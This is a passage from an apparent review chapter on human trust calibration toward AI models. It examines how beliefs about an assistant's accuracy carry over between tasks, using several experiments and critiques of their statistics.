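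The journalist's case is less clear. Developers have often trained models on far more English than Spanish, so she should have expected some weakness in the assistant's Spanish. If its Spanish is about as weak as is usual for assistants, her opinion of its English shouldn't change, and the strict standard gives the right answer. If its Spanish is worse than that, she has some evidence that the whole model is weak, and should expect slightly less of its English until she has seen enough of it to judge directly.

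How to interpret the experiments depends on how much trust should carry over. Biswas and colleagues measured a carry-over of about 0.3, which is plainly wrong if the right figure is zero, slightly too high if it is 0.2 and far too low if it is 0.8.

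## How far people carry beliefs from one task to the next

Some of the 0.3 that Biswas and colleagues measured may come from general trust in machines rather than carry-over, because a person with that trust will expect a lot of the assistant on every task, whatever she has just seen it do.

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues recruited American adults online and kept 240 after excluding 53 who had failed comprehension checks or broken the rules, for instance by trying to reach the stored solutions. Each participant completed three blocks of ten questions. In the grammar block they judged whether a sentence was correct, in the travel block they planned a one-day itinerary, and in the visual block they answered everyday questions about a picture. The assistant was a script, not a live model, so at its fixed accuracy rates of 30%, 60% and 90% it gave exactly 3, 6 and 9 right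 answers per block, with the mistakes placed at random.

These rates put the three tasks in the same order as language models' scores on published tests have tended to, though they do not match any particular model. The grammar rate is odd because it is worse than chance. A sentence is either correct or not, so random guessing would have been right about half the time, and a participant who always chose the opposite of the assistant's answer would have scored 7 out of 10. Few people will meet a commercial assistant this bad at a yes-or-no task.

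Before each block, participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. On each question they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer, and they earned a bonus for accurate work. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had answered the question themselves, and gave a new estimate. Each of the 240 participants went through 30 questions, for a total of 7,200 rounds. Participants did the three tasks in one of the six possible orders, assigned at random.

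The main analysis asks how well a person's last estimate on one task predicts her first estimate on the next. Every participant moved to a new task twice, which gives 480 cases. In simplified form, the regression is:

first estimate on new task = constant + β × last estimate on previous task + adjustments for task, position and person

Biswas and colleagues estimated β at 0.296, so someone whose belief was 80 at the end of the travel block would start the grammar block about 12 points higher than someone whose belief was 40. A simpler regression that didn't adjust for the person gave 0.432, which would make the difference about 17 points.

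Participants seem to have had little idea of which tasks the assistant would do well. Among people with the same last estimate, first estimates were about half a point lower for travel than for grammar and about two and a half points lower for visual questions, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The assistant's true rates were 30 points higher for travel than for grammar and 60 points higher for visual questions. Participants could infer almost nothing about the assistant's accuracy from a task's name, so their first estimates must have had another basis.

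### Learning at half speed within a task

Once a block began, participants could learn the assistant's accuracy directly, and Biswas and colleagues compared their learning with the Beta–Binomial model. To find *n₀*, the firmness of a person's starting belief, they asked each participant before the block what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were correct (*b⁺*) and what she would believe if it were wrong (*b⁻*). Under the model, those two beliefs differ by 100/(*n₀* + 1), so:

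*n₀* = 100 / (*b⁺* − *b⁻*) − 1

Suppose a participant starts at 60 and says that she would go up to 68 after a correct answer and down to 48 after a wrong one. The gap is 20, so her *n₀* is 4. If the assistant then gets the first question right, the model moves her by (100 − 60)/(4 + 1), or 8 points, exactly as she said. Biswas and colleagues calculated such a step for every answer and estimated σ in:

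actual step = σ × step in the model

A σ of 1 would mean that participants learned at the model's rate, but the estimate was 0.52. A participant who should have gone from 60 to 68 would typically have gone to about 64, half as far as she had predicted she would.

Over a whole block, the shortfall could be large. Someone who starts the grammar block at 70, also with an *n₀* of 4, and sees the assistant get 3 of 10 answers right would end at 41 under the model. If she moves 0.52 times as far, she ends at 55 and still expects the assistant to be right more often than not.

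The estimate of 0.52 uses only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds, because many participants gave hypothetical answers that failed the quality checks, for example by moving in the wrong direction. With looser checks and substitute values for *n₀*, the analysis covered up to 6,560 rounds, and σ stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. These estimates may still be somewhat low, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely with a slider, and random error in a regression's predictor pulls the slope towards zero. Even participants who learned at exactly the model's rate could have produced an estimate below 1.

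Biswas and colleagues call this slow learning "conservatism", a term from 1960s psychology research that found the same tendency in other judgements. It seems at odds with algorithm aversion, the excessive loss of trust after a few visible errors. But σ averages over the assistant's right and wrong answers, so a value of one half could result from a strong reaction to some errors and almost no reaction to most successes.

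### Carry-over or a trusting disposition

Slow learning makes the main result harder to interpret, because a person's last estimate on a task still depends heavily on her first. For example, two participants might do the travel block first, one who trusts machines and starts at 77, and one who is wary and starts at 60. After both see the assistant get 6 answers in 10 right, the first drops to 69 and the second stays at 60. If they then forget the travel block entirely, they start the grammar block at 77 and 60 again. The participant with the higher last estimate on travel also has the higher first estimate on grammar, though neither has carried anything over.

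The 17-point gap in this example is realistic. Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire that scored their general readiness to trust automation from 1 to 5. Each extra point went with a first estimate on a task that was 8.4 points higher, so people who scored 4 would start about 17 points higher than people who scored 2.

Biswas and colleagues tried to allow for such differences. Their main regression gives each participant a personal baseline, but it assumes this baseline is unrelated to her last estimate on the previous task. Both are high for a trusting person, so β includes some of the effect of her disposition. When they added two traits to the regression, knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, β hardly changed, at 0.297. But they did not add the score for readiness to trust automation, the trait most likely to cause this problem.

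A stricter analysis in their appendix, which they do not discuss, compares each participant only with herself. It tests whether a participant whose belief was higher at the end of the second task than at the end of the first also started the third task with a higher belief than she started the second. This comparison removes the influence of any stable trait, and most of the effect disappears. The table includes this estimate with the others, along with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Its last row uses the assistant's true accuracy on the previous task instead of the participant's belief.

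| What predicts the first estimate on the new task | Treatment of differences between people | Extra points for every 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Last estimate on the previous task | None | 4.3 (3.4 to 5.2) |
| Last estimate on the previous task | A personal baseline, assumed unrelated to that estimate | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Last estimate on the previous task | Each person compared only with herself | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) |
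| Assistant's true accuracy on the previous task | Balanced by random order | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.3) |

The estimated carry-over shrinks as an analysis removes more of the stable differences between people. But the estimate of 0.4 is probably too low, because each person contributes only two starting points and the method is known to be biased downward with so few. Suppose a participant begins the second task unusually high for a temporary reason, such as a good mood. She learns slowly, so she finishes it high as well. Her final estimate has then risen from the first task to the second, but her starting estimate will probably fall from the second task to the third as the mood passes. These opposite changes hide some of whatever she did carry over. The true figure is probably between 0.4 and 3 points for every 10, which is too wide a range to show much about how well people generalize.

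### Evidence from the random order

The last row of the table does not have this problem. Participants were randomly assigned to do either grammar or visual questions just before the travel block, so trusting people were no more likely to come from one than from the other. On average, first estimates were 0.088 points higher for each extra point of true accuracy on the previous task. People who had just finished the visual block, where the assistant was right 9 times in 10, expected its accuracy on the next task to be about 5 points higher than people who had just finished the grammar block did, where it was right 3 times in 10. The effect is small, but it is the best evidence in the experiment that what people saw on one task changed what they expected on another.

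When the regression also includes the participant's last estimate, the effect of true accuracy shrinks to 0.018 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Biswas and colleagues take this to mean that impressions, not the assistant's actual performance, shape the next estimate. That is plausible but not surprising. Participants knew about the assistant's performance only through what they had seen and made of it, so the true rate adds little once the analysis includes their belief. The result does not show that the assistant's accuracy on the previous task made no difference.

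Dividing the 5.3-point difference by the gap between the two groups' beliefs at the end of the previous task gives the carry-over per point of belief. If slow learning left a gap of 30 points instead of the full 60, the carry-over is about 0.18 per point. If the gap was only 20 points, it is about 0.26. Both rates are fairly close to the published 0.296, but the gaps they rely on are guesses.

The comparison may also miss some carry-over. By the third task, everyone had seen both of the other tasks, and the random order changed only which of the two they had seen more recently. If people based their third starting estimate equally on everything they had seen, the order would not affect it, and this half of the data would show no effect even if they carried over a good deal.

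A more serious limitation is that each kind of task always had the same accuracy level. The assistant was right 90% of the time on visual questions and on no other kind. Participants who came from the visual block had seen more correct answers than those who came from grammar, but they had also seen the assistant recognise things in pictures, which might impress people at any success rate. Biswas and colleagues wanted each participant to meet several accuracy levels, and they kept the realistic order of difficulty. They could have separated accuracy from task type by rotating the levels across tasks, so that some participants met an assistant that was excellent at grammar and poor with pictures.

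### Errors on one crop and reliance on another

A cleaner test keeps the assistant's performance on one task the same for everyone and randomly varies its performance on the other. Erlei and colleagues did this in a 2024 experiment on watering two fictional crops, with 611 people from Britain and the United States. Participants based their predictions on hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For one crop, a hint to ignore the temperature and concentrate on the wind made the job fairly easy. For the other, they had to work out the pattern themselves.

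Participants first studied 20 past rounds that showed the AI's prediction and its error for each crop, along with a graph of the errors. They then made 10 practice predictions with feedback, followed by 10 that could earn them money. They could use the AI's number in place of their own only in these last 10, and they chose separately for each crop whether to do so. By then they had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop.

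One group had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. A second group's AI was equally good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one, and a third group's AI had the opposite pattern. Erlei and colleagues tested all three AIs in two settings. In the steady setting, crops varied a little at random every round, and a flawed AI was badly wrong in about half the rounds. In the erratic setting, most rounds had no random variation but a few had a lot, and a flawed AI was moderately wrong every time. The table shows how often people handed a prediction to the AI when it was as good as possible at making it.

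| Prediction | Setting | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crop | Steady | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop | Erratic | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop | Steady | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop | Erratic | 71% | 82% |

In both the steady and erratic settings, people relied on the AI for the easy crop 11 percentage points less often when it made mistakes on the hard crop. People were assigned to groups at random, so differences in how trusting they were cannot explain this. The statistical evidence is weaker in the erratic setting, where the difference is significant after correction for multiple tests only if the regression controls for people's attitudes to risk and ease with numbers.

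This was disuse, since at least 95% of the participants whose AI was good at both crops were less accurate on the easy crop than the AI. Among those whose AI failed on the hard crop in the steady setting, the average person's prediction for the easy crop was off by about 8 units of water, and the AI's by 2.5. Each unit cost one coin, so keeping their own prediction cost the average person nearly 6 coins, or about 40p, if the experimenters drew that round for payment. This disuse is harder to defend than the carry-over among the three tasks, because these participants had already seen 30 of the AI's results on the easy crop.

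The experiment measured reliance, and trust did not always change with it. In the steady setting, people whose AI failed on the hard crop also had less confidence in its predictions for the easy one. In the erratic setting, they used the AI less even though their confidence in those predictions and their estimates of its accuracy barely changed. They did rate the AI as a whole less reliable and less trustworthy, which may have been enough to reduce their use of it.

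The results for the hard crop are more puzzling. In the steady setting, errors on the easy crop made no significant difference to reliance on the AI for the hard one. In the erratic setting, they raised it from 71% to 82%. Participants in that group thought less of the AI in general but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, which Erlei and colleagues say they did not expect. One possible explanation is that an AI that gets the easy crop wrong and the hard one right looks like a specialist. The increase is from one of four comparisons and in an unpredicted direction, so it needs replicating before anyone relies much on it.

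The difference between the crops may have more to do with how confident people were in predicting without the AI. On the easy crop, 40% of participants had a fair amount or a lot of confidence in their own predictions, compared with 13% on the hard crop, where a quarter had none. Someone who loses faith in the AI can fall back on her own judgement on the easy crop, but on the hard crop she may keep using the AI because she has nothing better to turn to.

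Erlei and colleagues also point out that the two tasks were very similar. Both were about how much water a crop needs, so some participants may have formed a single opinion of the AI as a predictor of irrigation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks as different as code repair and tenancy advice. The researchers also varied only the AI's failures, so they did not test whether success on one task makes people rely too much on an assistant for another.

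### One writing assistant in two languages

In 2025, Biswas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a more ordinary activity. They paid bilingual professional writers to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, and promised bonuses for the most persuasive. The writers had an assistant based on a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which performed worse in Spanish than in English on tests of following instructions and producing persuasive text. Sixteen writers began in English and sixteen in Spanish.

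The assistant's most popular feature wrote new text on request. Writers who began in English used it 28 times on their English advertisement, while those who began in Spanish used it 10 times (p = 0.04). The finished English advertisements also resembled the assistant's text more closely when the writer had begun in English. On the Spanish advertisement, too, writers who began in English used the feature more than those who began in Spanish (p = 0.017). Biswas and colleagues conclude that a weak first experience in Spanish made writers use the assistant less in English, where it performed better.

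Tiredness or fading novelty cannot explain both results, because either would have reduced use on the second advertisement whichever language came first. But the group that began in English used the feature more in *both* languages. Carry-over would produce this pattern, but so would a few keen users who happened to be in that group. With only 28 uses among 16 writers, a handful of people could account for most of the difference. The significance tests account for that kind of chance, but the two results come from the same 32 people and do not confirm each other independently.

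It is also unclear whether expectations caused the change. A writer who found the Spanish drafts poor may have decided that the assistant was weak at everything. She may just as easily have written her first advertisement mostly by hand and kept working that way out of habit. Counting how often she used a feature cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Biswas and colleagues then asked whether lower use made the advertisements worse. They gave 720 people £1.50 each to divide between themselves and the charity after reading one of the texts. Donations for English advertisements did not differ by whether the writer had started in English or in Spanish. This is little evidence about the harm done by carry-over, because the wording hardly affected donations in general. On average, people gave about as much after reading the charity's plain mission statement.

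Models have been trained on a great deal of text in both English and Spanish, and Biswas and colleagues suggest that the effect would be larger with a language that models handle less well. They also acknowledge that a very obvious gap in quality might instead help writers judge the AI separately in each language. The crop experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since participants used the AI less on the easy crop even after seeing separate graphs of its errors on each crop.

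In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from three AI advisers and later chose among them for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards the advisers whose recommendations fitted their own values. But participants were choosing among several advisers, whose role changed along with the tasks, so the study does not show how much of a person's opinion of one assistant carries over to a new task.

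An experiment by Pareek and colleagues, which Biswas and colleagues summarise, is closer. Participants classified familiar and unfamiliar kinds of items with an AI's help, and their trust in it on the unfamiliar items depended on how it had done on the familiar ones. Carrying trust over looks more sensible here than with the crops. People can tell when an AI is wrong about something they know well, and if they cannot judge its other answers, its record on familiar items may be the best evidence they have.

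## Which tasks people treat as alike

The experiments described so far each used two or three kinds of task that researchers had picked. People use a general-purpose assistant for far more kinds, and whenever they see an answer they have to decide, usually without noticing, which other tasks it is relevant to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule a person follows the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives the probability the person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly.

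### Measuring one pair of questions at a time

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey. Each respondent read a question, say about metabolism, and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. The respondent then saw the model's answer to a different question, say about chemistry, and could revise the first estimate. The change in the estimate showed how that one answer affected the respondent's expectations. The survey did not name the model. Each respondent completed 15 such pairs for a flat payment of $2.50.

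The survey's questions came from two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, literature, law and business. BIG-Bench Hard consists of puzzles meant to be difficult for language models, and the survey used 22 of its tasks. Together, the two collections supplied 79 tasks and 16,347 questions, each with a single right answer that a program could check.

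When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most respondents did not change their estimate. Collecting more random pairs would have wasted most of the budget, so they trained a small language model, BERT, on earlier responses to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly showed those in the next round. Seven rounds gave 18,480 responses. A final set of 492 pairs, each rated by at least eight people, served as a test, for a total of 18,972 examples. The collection contains many more connected pairs than a random sample would, so the share of changed estimates in it does not show how often people generalize in ordinary use.

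### What the text of two questions predicts

Vafa and colleagues then tried to predict which of the 492 test pairs had changed most raters' beliefs. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. A method that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same one of the 79 tasks raised the score to 0.69, and BERT, given the text of both questions, reached 0.81. People evidently share a sense of which questions are alike that is finer than the subject labels.

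The figure of 0.81 probably overstates how well the method works. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that BERT had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it had rated least likely. Pairs from the two extremes are easier to tell apart than typical pairs. Only 43% of the test pairs changed most raters' beliefs, so even if all of those came from the "most likely" group, BERT was wrong about more than a third of that group.

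Some of the connections follow subject matter. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about metabolism questions, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic questions. But respondents who explained their ratings did not always reason this way. One thought that both questions could be answered by searching online, and concluded that the model would do badly. Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." These respondents seem to group tasks by what they suppose a machine does, such as searching or calculating. On that reasoning, the web designer might group her budget with her script, because both look like work for a computer, but not with the letter to her landlord.

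Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict whether beliefs would change for 10,000 random pairs of questions, supposing once that the model being judged had answered the first question correctly and once that it hadn't. The average predicted chance of a change was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on data with many related pairs, but the survey responses showed the same asymmetry. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, because a failure is stronger evidence to someone who expected success.

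### A better model with worse results

An ordinary test fixes its questions in advance, so a model that does at least as well as another on every question can never score lower. Vafa and colleagues propose instead to score a model on the questions people choose to give it, which depend on what those people have concluded about it. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary models.

Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic and gives it nothing else. She assumes that the second can do any mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 right and the second gets 200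 out of 300. The more capable model therefore has the lower success rate on the work she gives it, 67% against 100%.

The second model also gave her 100 more right answers, so she is not necessarily worse off. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer −*c*, and a question she keeps for herself 0. She gains 100 from the first model and 200 − 100*c* from the second, so the second is worse for her only if *c* is greater than 1. At *c* = 9, which might be about right for some legal or medical questions, she loses 700 with the second model. If she had known about the gap in single-variable calculus, she would have gained 200 whatever the value of *c*.

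Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models, provided that the better one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. It does not show that real users choose questions in a way that produces a reversal.

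### Testing eight models against people's expectations

To see whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues put 500 random pairs of questions to eight language models of the time. For each pair, they checked whether the model got the first question right, estimated how confident a person would then be that it would get the second right, and compared that belief with the model's actual answer. A belief *b*, between 0 and 1, scored *b* if the model was right and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong, and they scaled the total so that a perfect score was 1. A larger α penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. It also implies a higher threshold for using the model. If a mistake is α times as bad as a right answer is good, a person should use the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for an α of 1 and 99% for an α of 99. The table shows five of the eight models.

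| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, came first at the 50% and 90% thresholds and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because people become too confident in them after a few good answers.

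That conclusion rests on small differences. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the published table has no margins of error. The score at this threshold is almost exactly people's average doubt, 1 − *b*, about the questions a model got wrong. The 0.013 gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca therefore means that people's beliefs were only about one point out of 100 higher on GPT-4's mistakes than on Alpaca's. A plausible reason is that GPT-4 got the first question right more often, which raised expectations for the second question even when GPT-4 then missed that one.

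The scores at the 50% threshold may depend little on how people generalize. If a person ignored everything she saw and always put the chance of a right answer at 62%, a model that got 35% of the questions right would score 0.46 and one that got 80% right would score 0.57, which is nearly the whole range in the table. GPT-4 could lead there almost entirely because it is right more often. With that same fixed estimate, every model would score 0.38 or 0.39 at the 99% threshold, close to what Vafa and colleagues found.

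No person made any of these judgements or chose any tasks. A formula produced the beliefs by shifting typical prior beliefs by amounts that depended on BERT's prediction. BERT's input included whether the first answer was right but not its wording. Average beliefs of around 60% also fit badly with the strictest threshold, since someone who needed to be 99% sure would hardly ever use a model she thought had a 60% chance of being right.

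Respondents made mistakes of the kind the theory predicts. Some saw Llama-2 (70B) keep track of football players who were swapping positions and became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. Others saw it answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy and expected it to recognise which of two stories described something clearly wrong, but it failed. These examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate such mistakes but don't show how common they are.

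Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison between people and language models, using school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents knew that an answer might have come from a person or an AI system, but not which. When a person was answering, the next answer was right more often when respondents were more confident that it would be. The relationship was much less clear for language models. The expectations people form about other people may fit people better than they fit AI systems, but the comparison covers only two subjects, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

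GPT-4 came out in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current assistants. A new version would probably need harder questions, because people can't become overconfident in a model that gets nearly everything right. It could also ask people for their beliefs directly instead of simulating them. Which tasks people treat as alike may have changed, as Vafa and colleagues expected would happen once people understood language models better.

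### Trust as a function over a space of tasks

Robotics researchers had already proposed a formal account of how the similarity between tasks affects trust. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment with a real household robot and with a simulated self-driving car in virtual reality. The 32 participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. For the household robot, the types were picking up objects and moving around a room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated the three again.

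After the demonstrations, participants' trust in a household task differed from their trust in the tasks they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if it was the same type of task and 1.78 points if it was the other type. Ratings also changed more for tasks of the same type, and the pattern held for the car. Soh and colleagues take the smaller change for the other type as evidence that trust carries over between types. That claim is weaker because they measure change as an absolute difference, so random variation, such as rating a task 4 and then 5 a few minutes later, would also produce an average above zero.

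Their preferred way to describe these results treats trust as a function over a space of tasks. Each task is a point, and tasks that people see as alike lie close together. Every task has a hidden score for how capable the robot seems to be at it, and a higher score means more trust. When the person sees the robot succeed at one task, the score for that task rises, and the scores for its neighbours rise with it. Starting from no observations, the rule is:

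change in score for task B = *k*(A, B) × change in score for task A

where *k*(A, B) = exp(−*d*²) and *d* is the distance between A and B in this space. The factor *k* is the counterpart of the fraction in the simple model of shared and specific ability, except that it depends on which two tasks they are. If a second script lay at a distance of 0.5 from the designer's first, *k* would be 0.78. A spreadsheet formula at a distance of 1 would get 0.37, and tenancy advice at a distance of 2 would get 0.02, or practically nothing.

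Soh and colleagues estimated the distances between tasks from their written descriptions. They converted each description into a list of numbers that reflects how its words are normally used, then trained a program on participants' ratings to turn those numbers into positions. Tasks of the same type ended up near one another, and the program could predict trust in a task whose ratings it had not been trained on. In one example, where the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the program predicted trust of 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1, for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana. It also predicted trust of 0.83 for navigating to the moon, because that description resembles other navigation tasks and the program has no information about physical limits.

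In the tests on unseen tasks, the best version, which combined the rule above with a small neural network, was off by about 0.16 on average. A model that keeps one trust score for the whole robot was off by 0.20 for the household tasks and 0.22 for the car. If the 0-to-1 scale just compresses the seven-point scale, the gain is about a quarter to a third of a point. A single trust score predicts much of how people rate a machine, and accounting for task similarity improves the prediction modestly. A questionnaire on general trust in the robot gave similar results. Its scores correlated at over 0.9 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as those participants had watched, and at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type.

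In a space like this, trust carries over from task A to task B exactly as it does from B to A. But participants expected more of the robot on easy tasks after seeing it succeed at a hard one than on hard tasks after seeing it succeed at an easy one. Soh and colleagues account for this by giving the model different starting expectations for different tasks.

Nobody appears to have fitted this model to people's trust in a chatbot. BERT's predictions in the survey come closest because they also estimate from wording alone which questions people connect. However, they predict only whether a belief changes, not by how much.

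Other studies of assistants show that trust differs between tasks, as the model requires, but they do not test the model itself. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks and rated their trust in it each time. The ratings differed significantly by task, but participants agreed only weakly on the order (Kendall's W of 0.20, where 1 would be complete agreement). Trust was lowest for drafting an email, which the researchers attribute to unease that the agent might take an irreversible step without asking first. A map of similar skills would not predict this, because it is a judgement about consequences. Bouyzourn and Birch found that computer science students trusted ChatGPT more than other students did for proofreading and writing. The computer science students may have carried over trust from code, which they can test, or they may be more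 willing to trust software.

### One answer against ten

Most random pairs in the survey led to no change in belief, but people who used one assistant for unrelated tasks did carry some trust from one to the next. Both findings can hold because people often do not react to a single answer, even when the next task is of exactly the same kind.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed each of the 7,200 belief reports from their three-task experiment. After seeing whether the assistant had got a question right, participants left their estimate for the next question of the same kind unchanged 67.3% of the time, and moved it by less than 5 points or not at all 76.4% of the time. Their learning at about half the model's rate was therefore partly an average of many reports that did not move and a minority that moved much more. Among the reports that moved, the estimated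 rate was 0.95, close to the model's, but this overstates how well participants learned because it excludes reports that should have moved and did not.

A person might feel slightly more confident after each right answer but move the slider only once the difference reaches 5 or 10 points. Biswas and colleagues cannot tell this apart from ignoring the answer, but they found that people were more likely to change their reports when an answer clashed more with what they expected. Some people do seem to have kept the same level of confidence throughout. A flat line best described the reports in more than a third of the task blocks that the researchers could classify. On average, participants who never moved the slider during the 30 rounds ended each task about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, while the others ended about 21 points away.

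If two thirds of people's reports do not change after one answer on the same task, a single answer about an unrelated subject should seldom change them. In the three-task experiment, six extra right answers on one task raised the first estimate on the next by about 5 points, or less than a point per answer. Hardly anyone would move a slider by one point. An average shift of that size could just as well come from one respondent in ten moving by 10 points and the rest not moving, which would also appear in the survey as a sparse pattern.

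The two studies' ways of asking for beliefs also pushed their results in opposite directions. Survey respondents had just given an estimate for the question they were about to rate again, and the easiest thing to do was repeat it. Participants in the three-task experiment had no estimate yet when they started a new task, so the last number they had given for the same assistant was an obvious place to start.

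The survey's language model was also anonymous, and respondents saw it answer only one question per pair. Participants in the experiment used one assistant for about half an hour of paid work and earned more when they used it well, so they had a reason to keep updating their opinion of it. Under the simple model of shared ability, though, anonymity should have had the opposite effect, because a person who knows nothing about a language model has more to learn from its first answer. Respondents may instead have given their opinion of language models in general, which one more answer would barely change. Neither study varied whether people knew the assistant, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

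Vafa and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people's beliefs after several answers could be calculated from their beliefs after single answers by applying Bayes' rule repeatedly under certain assumptions. The calculation would fail if people discard answers that seem minor, because even ten such answers would then have no effect. It would work better if people remember small impressions that they don't report. In that case, the survey's unchanged estimates would not reflect some of the carry-over that builds up in longer use.

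## Judging an assistant by what people find hard

How much one answer changes what people expect of an assistant depends partly on how hard the question looks. If the assistant gets the web designer's budget total wrong, she may lose a lot of faith in it, because she thinks anyone can add up. If it repairs a script she has spent a week trying to fix, she may start to think it can do almost anything. In both cases she would be assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. But neither result is necessarily strong evidence about the assistant's other abilities.

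### Why an easy mistake looks damning

This way of judging works well for people. Dreyfuss and Raux describe it with a model in which each person has a single level of ability in a subject and each problem a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Test designers use models of this kind to grade pupils.

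As an invented example, suppose strong pupils solve 95 in 100 easy problems and 60 in 100 hard ones, while weak pupils solve 70 in 100 easy problems and 15 in 100 hard ones. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak should revise that opinion as follows.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
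| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Success on an easy problem | 58% | 41% |
| Success on a hard problem | 80% | 51% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 14% | 21% |

The easy mistake lowers the teacher's expectations twice as much as the hard one. That difference would be wrong for an assistant whose mistakes don't follow human difficulty. If strong assistants solved 90 in 100 problems of each kind and weak ones solved 60, a single mistake on either kind would lower the chance that an assistant was strong from 50% to 20%. In the simple model of shared and specific ability, the right comparison was with how well assistants usually do a task, but someone who projects compares the assistant with how well people usually do it.

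Projection can be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

At λ = 0 a person does not project human difficulty onto the AI, and at λ = 1 she judges it only by what people find hard. The paper shows that a sensible person could arrive at this formula by starting from human difficulty and adjusting for whatever she has vaguely gathered about AI. The vaguer that information, the larger her λ should be. The paper therefore takes no position on whether projection is an error. Someone who ignored difficulty and learned about each task separately might need much more experience to reach a useful opinion. Projection does harm to the extent that AI and human difficulty differ, and measurements of difficulty concordance are mixed.

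### School mathematics with ChatGPT

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI's success. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right and the adults about 67%, but it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including some that nearly every adult solved.

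That December, 911 people estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved each of ten problems, and 222 others made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried to solve each problem themselves, and accurate estimates raised their chance of a bonus. Neither group knew about the other, and nothing in the instructions referred to difficulty.

On average, people estimated that ChatGPT had an 80% chance of solving a mathematics problem, which was almost exactly right. But they put its chance at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when it was actually near 80% at every level of difficulty. Their estimates fell by 0.32 points for each extra point of difficulty.

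Estimates for another person fell about twice as steeply, by 0.67 points. The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project human difficulty onto it only partly, or that they project fully but think machines are better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux find some support for the second explanation. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates fell by 0.35 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who give high estimates have less room to vary them.

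Next, about 810 participants estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving one very hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and estimated again. The hard problems ChatGPT solved were on average about 80 points harder than the easy ones. At the published slope of 0.164, solving a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. After a failure, the slope was 0.076 and the gap in difficulty was 68 points, so failing an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

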